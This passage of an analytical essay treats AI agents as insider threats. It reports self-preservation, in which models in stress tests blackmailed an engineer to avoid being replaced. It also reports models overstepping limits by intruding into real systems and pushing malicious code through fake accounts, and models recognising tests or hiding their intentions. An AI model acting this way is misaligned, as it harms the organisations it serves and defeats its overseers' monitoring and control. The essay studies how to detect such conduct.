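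Another concern is what happens to people after a false alarm. The Oxford team makes the usual point that alerts are not evidence of wrongdoing, but warns that some organisations may have a legal duty to follow up every alert, even during a trial. Under such a duty, a trial like Oxford's would mean inquiries into more than 4,000 people.

Monitoring may also discourage the people who report crimes. An employee who collects evidence of a superior's fraud has to open files outside their normal work, which is what a detector like Facade flags. Others may become less loyal to an employer that watches them. In the ACFE survey, tips from employees exposed about 24% of frauds and the two kinds of monitoring exposed 5%. If new monitoring made employees one-fifth less likely to report what they saw, the lost tips could cancel out nearly everything monitoring found.

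Nobody has measured whether this happens at that scale, and a company can do both. Frauds in organisations with a formal way to report them lasted a median of 11 months and cost 100,000 dollars, compared with 17 months and 150,000 dollars elsewhere. Those organisations may also have had better controls in general, so the reporting channel probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But a hotline costs little, collects nothing about people whom nobody has accused, and lets colleagues report what they know about someone's intentions.

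## AI agents considered as insiders

Companies now give AI agents some of the access they once gave only to employees. The agents may send emails, edit files or approve payments. Each has an account and permissions, and its actions are logged. Some companies and security agencies have therefore begun to describe agents as insiders, but they don't all mean the same thing by the term.

### Mistakes, hijacking and harmful goals

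In 2025, Anthropic tested whether language models would act against a company that had given them access. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes stress tests in simulated companies, where leading models under enough pressure took harmful actions to reach their goals or to stay in operation. In one scenario, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the change was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer. Anthropic then tested 16 models and found that the problem also occurred in other developers' models.

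These tests show that a model can act against an organisation without an attacker's help, but they can't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. An agent there would rarely learn from the same emails that it is being replaced and that the engineer responsible is having an affair.

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, uses the comparison more broadly. He wants companies to treat advanced models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, whether or not it is malicious. Companies already use most of his remedies for powerful employees, such as limiting privileges and logging activity. The controls must sit outside the model so that it can't tamper with them, and an authorised person must always be able to stop it mid-task.

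Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, compares this to a bank not letting a brilliant analyst sign for the treasury account, and says that organisations solved the problem for people generations ago. Limiting authority solves part of the problem, because it limits the possible loss whatever the analyst or agent intends. But engineers who steal designs often take files they need for their work, and permissions can't prevent that without stopping the work. Nadella's emergency brake also depends on somebody noticing in time that something is wrong.

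Government guidance focuses more on attackers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider while it appears to work normally. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks, and note that rules designed for people don't always suit AI agents.

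*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses "agentic insider threat" for an agent that acquired subtly wrong goals in training, passes every safety test and misbehaves only in unfamiliar situations. It concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This is true by definition, because an agent that failed a test would not meet the definition, so the conclusion does not indicate how many such agents exist.

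### Agents without a normal past

The agencies recommend comparing agents with behavioural baselines, as PRODIGAL did with employees. How well this works should depend on what has gone wrong:

| What goes wrong | Nearest human case | Is there a clean past for comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a mistake | Careless insider | Usually |
| An attacker takes over the agent | Masquerader | Yes, from before the takeover |
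| The agent does harm under pressure | Employee who turns | Yes, from before the pressure |
| The agent acquired a harmful goal in training | Spy who joined in order to spy | No |

Comparing the agent with its peers may not help in the last case either, because all of them may be copies of the same model. Baselines also go out of date when a company installs a new model, since every agent's behaviour may change on the same day.

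Unusual behaviour is no more reliable as a sign of malice in AI agents than it is in people. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant was carrying out its user's request in a way the user had not explicitly approved, but in a log its actions could look like a deliberate attack on the other customer.

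A malicious person can also hide behind an agent. In one of the agencies' examples, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. A detector that saw only the agent's actions would miss the person who caused them. The agencies recommend monitoring prompts as well as actions, and denying high-risk agents permission to change logs. But agents' logs can be long and repetitive, which makes the important parts hard to find.

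### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a few serious cases can be hard to find. During tests of their hacking skills, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems four times. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The logs therefore record real intrusions, but what they imply about the model depends on whether it believed the targets were real.

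Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did and wrote. It found a fourth in August 2026, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The first search had missed a whole set of transcripts, much as ELICIT's sensors missed two staged thefts because the traffic bypassed them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

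If the first scan were a ranking, its AUC would be at least 0.98, because all the incidents were in the 1.9% of transcripts it flagged. But it flagged about 2.3 million transcripts for every incident. At DARPA's rate of 60 reviews a day, one person would need about 420 years to read all the flagged transcripts. So a scan for malicious agents, too, can have a high AUC and still produce very few useful leads, although a language model can make the second stage of review practical.

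If Claude wrongly considers an action acceptable when taking it, another copy of Claude may make the same mistake when reviewing it. Nadella's principles address this weakness by forbidding any model to be responsible for verifying its own work. The wider search found all four known incidents, but with so few cases, its true recall could be as low as about 40%. All four also came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so they are not independent examples.

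Anthropic isn't the only developer affected. In September, METR's president testified to a US Senate subcommittee about an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and about patterns across the industry (Painter, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

### Running the same situation again

Researchers can put a model in the same situation many times, which they can't do with an employee. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude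 Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 36% if the runs are independent. Nobody could estimate such a rate for Helen Marsh, because the company can't repeat her Tuesday under the same conditions. If an agent had copied the 46 files instead, the company could restore the same files and instructions, remove the email about the customer visit, and run the agent again. If the agent then usually didn't copy the files, the visit would probably explain the behaviour. The company would need many runs, because an agent can act differently given the same prompt.

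Rare behaviour also takes many runs to find. If a model misbehaved in 1 run in 10,000, testers would have a 99.6% chance of seeing nothing wrong in 43 runs. They would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and those runs would cover only one situation.

Copies of an AI model share the same training, so a fault found in one is probably present in all of them. By contrast, an employer who catches one employee stealing learns little about the others. Once a fault is found, the developer can fix or withdraw the model everywhere, but until then every copy may fail in the same way when it encounters the same situation.

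The shortage of test cases has shaped nearly all research on human insiders, but it may matter much less for agents, because testers can record thousands of harmful runs and compare them with innocent runs of the same task. With that many runs, they could measure a detector's recall far more precisely than they can with CERT's five insiders.

But running a staged agent scenario more times doesn't make it more realistic, because it still reflects its authors' ideas, just as staged thefts do. A thousand runs of the blackmail scenario would still test one plot, much as the 70 insiders in CERT's release 4.2 follow only three scripts.

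### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives analysts evidence they rarely have about people. The agencies recommend checking whether an agent's actions match its stated intentions. Nadella calls readable reasoning "non-negotiable", but says companies can't depend on it because nobody yet knows how to make models' outputs consistently faithful.

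Written reasoning is probably better at revealing a harmful plan than at ruling one out. Suppose a model with a harmful aim mentions it in 60% of runs, while harmless runs contain a similar statement 1 time in 10,000. Finding such a statement would multiply the odds of a harmful aim by 6,000, but finding none would reduce them by only about 60%. The absence would mean even less if the model had learned to leave such statements out. The agencies say that some AI systems have already shown they can hide their intentions.

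### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Either would produce good behaviour in the test, so the test logs alone aren't enough to tell which it was. A better experiment would remove the clues that reveal the test, one at a time, and check whether the good behaviour persists.

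Human experiments have a similar problem, since MITRE's volunteers had permission to act as thieves. But an employer can usually watch real employees at work without telling them they are being tested, while a model may have learned to recognise tests. Repeating the test doesn't solve this, because if a model recognises it every time, 30,000 good runs may be no better evidence of how it behaves at work than a single one.

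A model can also mistake a real system for a simulated one. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were given instructions that described a simulation, but the systems they entered were real. A model that behaves well in real work but recklessly in exercises is dangerous if it can't tell the two apart.

### METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely, partly because the company's models probably lack strong covert abilities. It also argues that safeguards such as automated monitoring after the event, restricted computing environments and reviews of code changes would probably limit the harm. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

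METR's reviewers were not convinced by much of the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was probably low as of July, but they attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubt that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

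This review gives an expert opinion on a document and does not measure how often the monitoring works. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR (2026) also received other material for a review of an earlier Anthropic report in March. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

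The public examples apparently made the monitoring look better than the full set did, so outsiders should be cautious about judging it from cases the developer selects. An outside group could run a more informative test by inserting staged misconduct into the transcripts without telling the monitoring team, as the ADAMS red team did with employees' logs. The group could then report how many of these cases the monitors caught and how many harmless transcripts they flagged. These results would matter more as models improve, because limited capability would no longer be a good reason to expect little harm.
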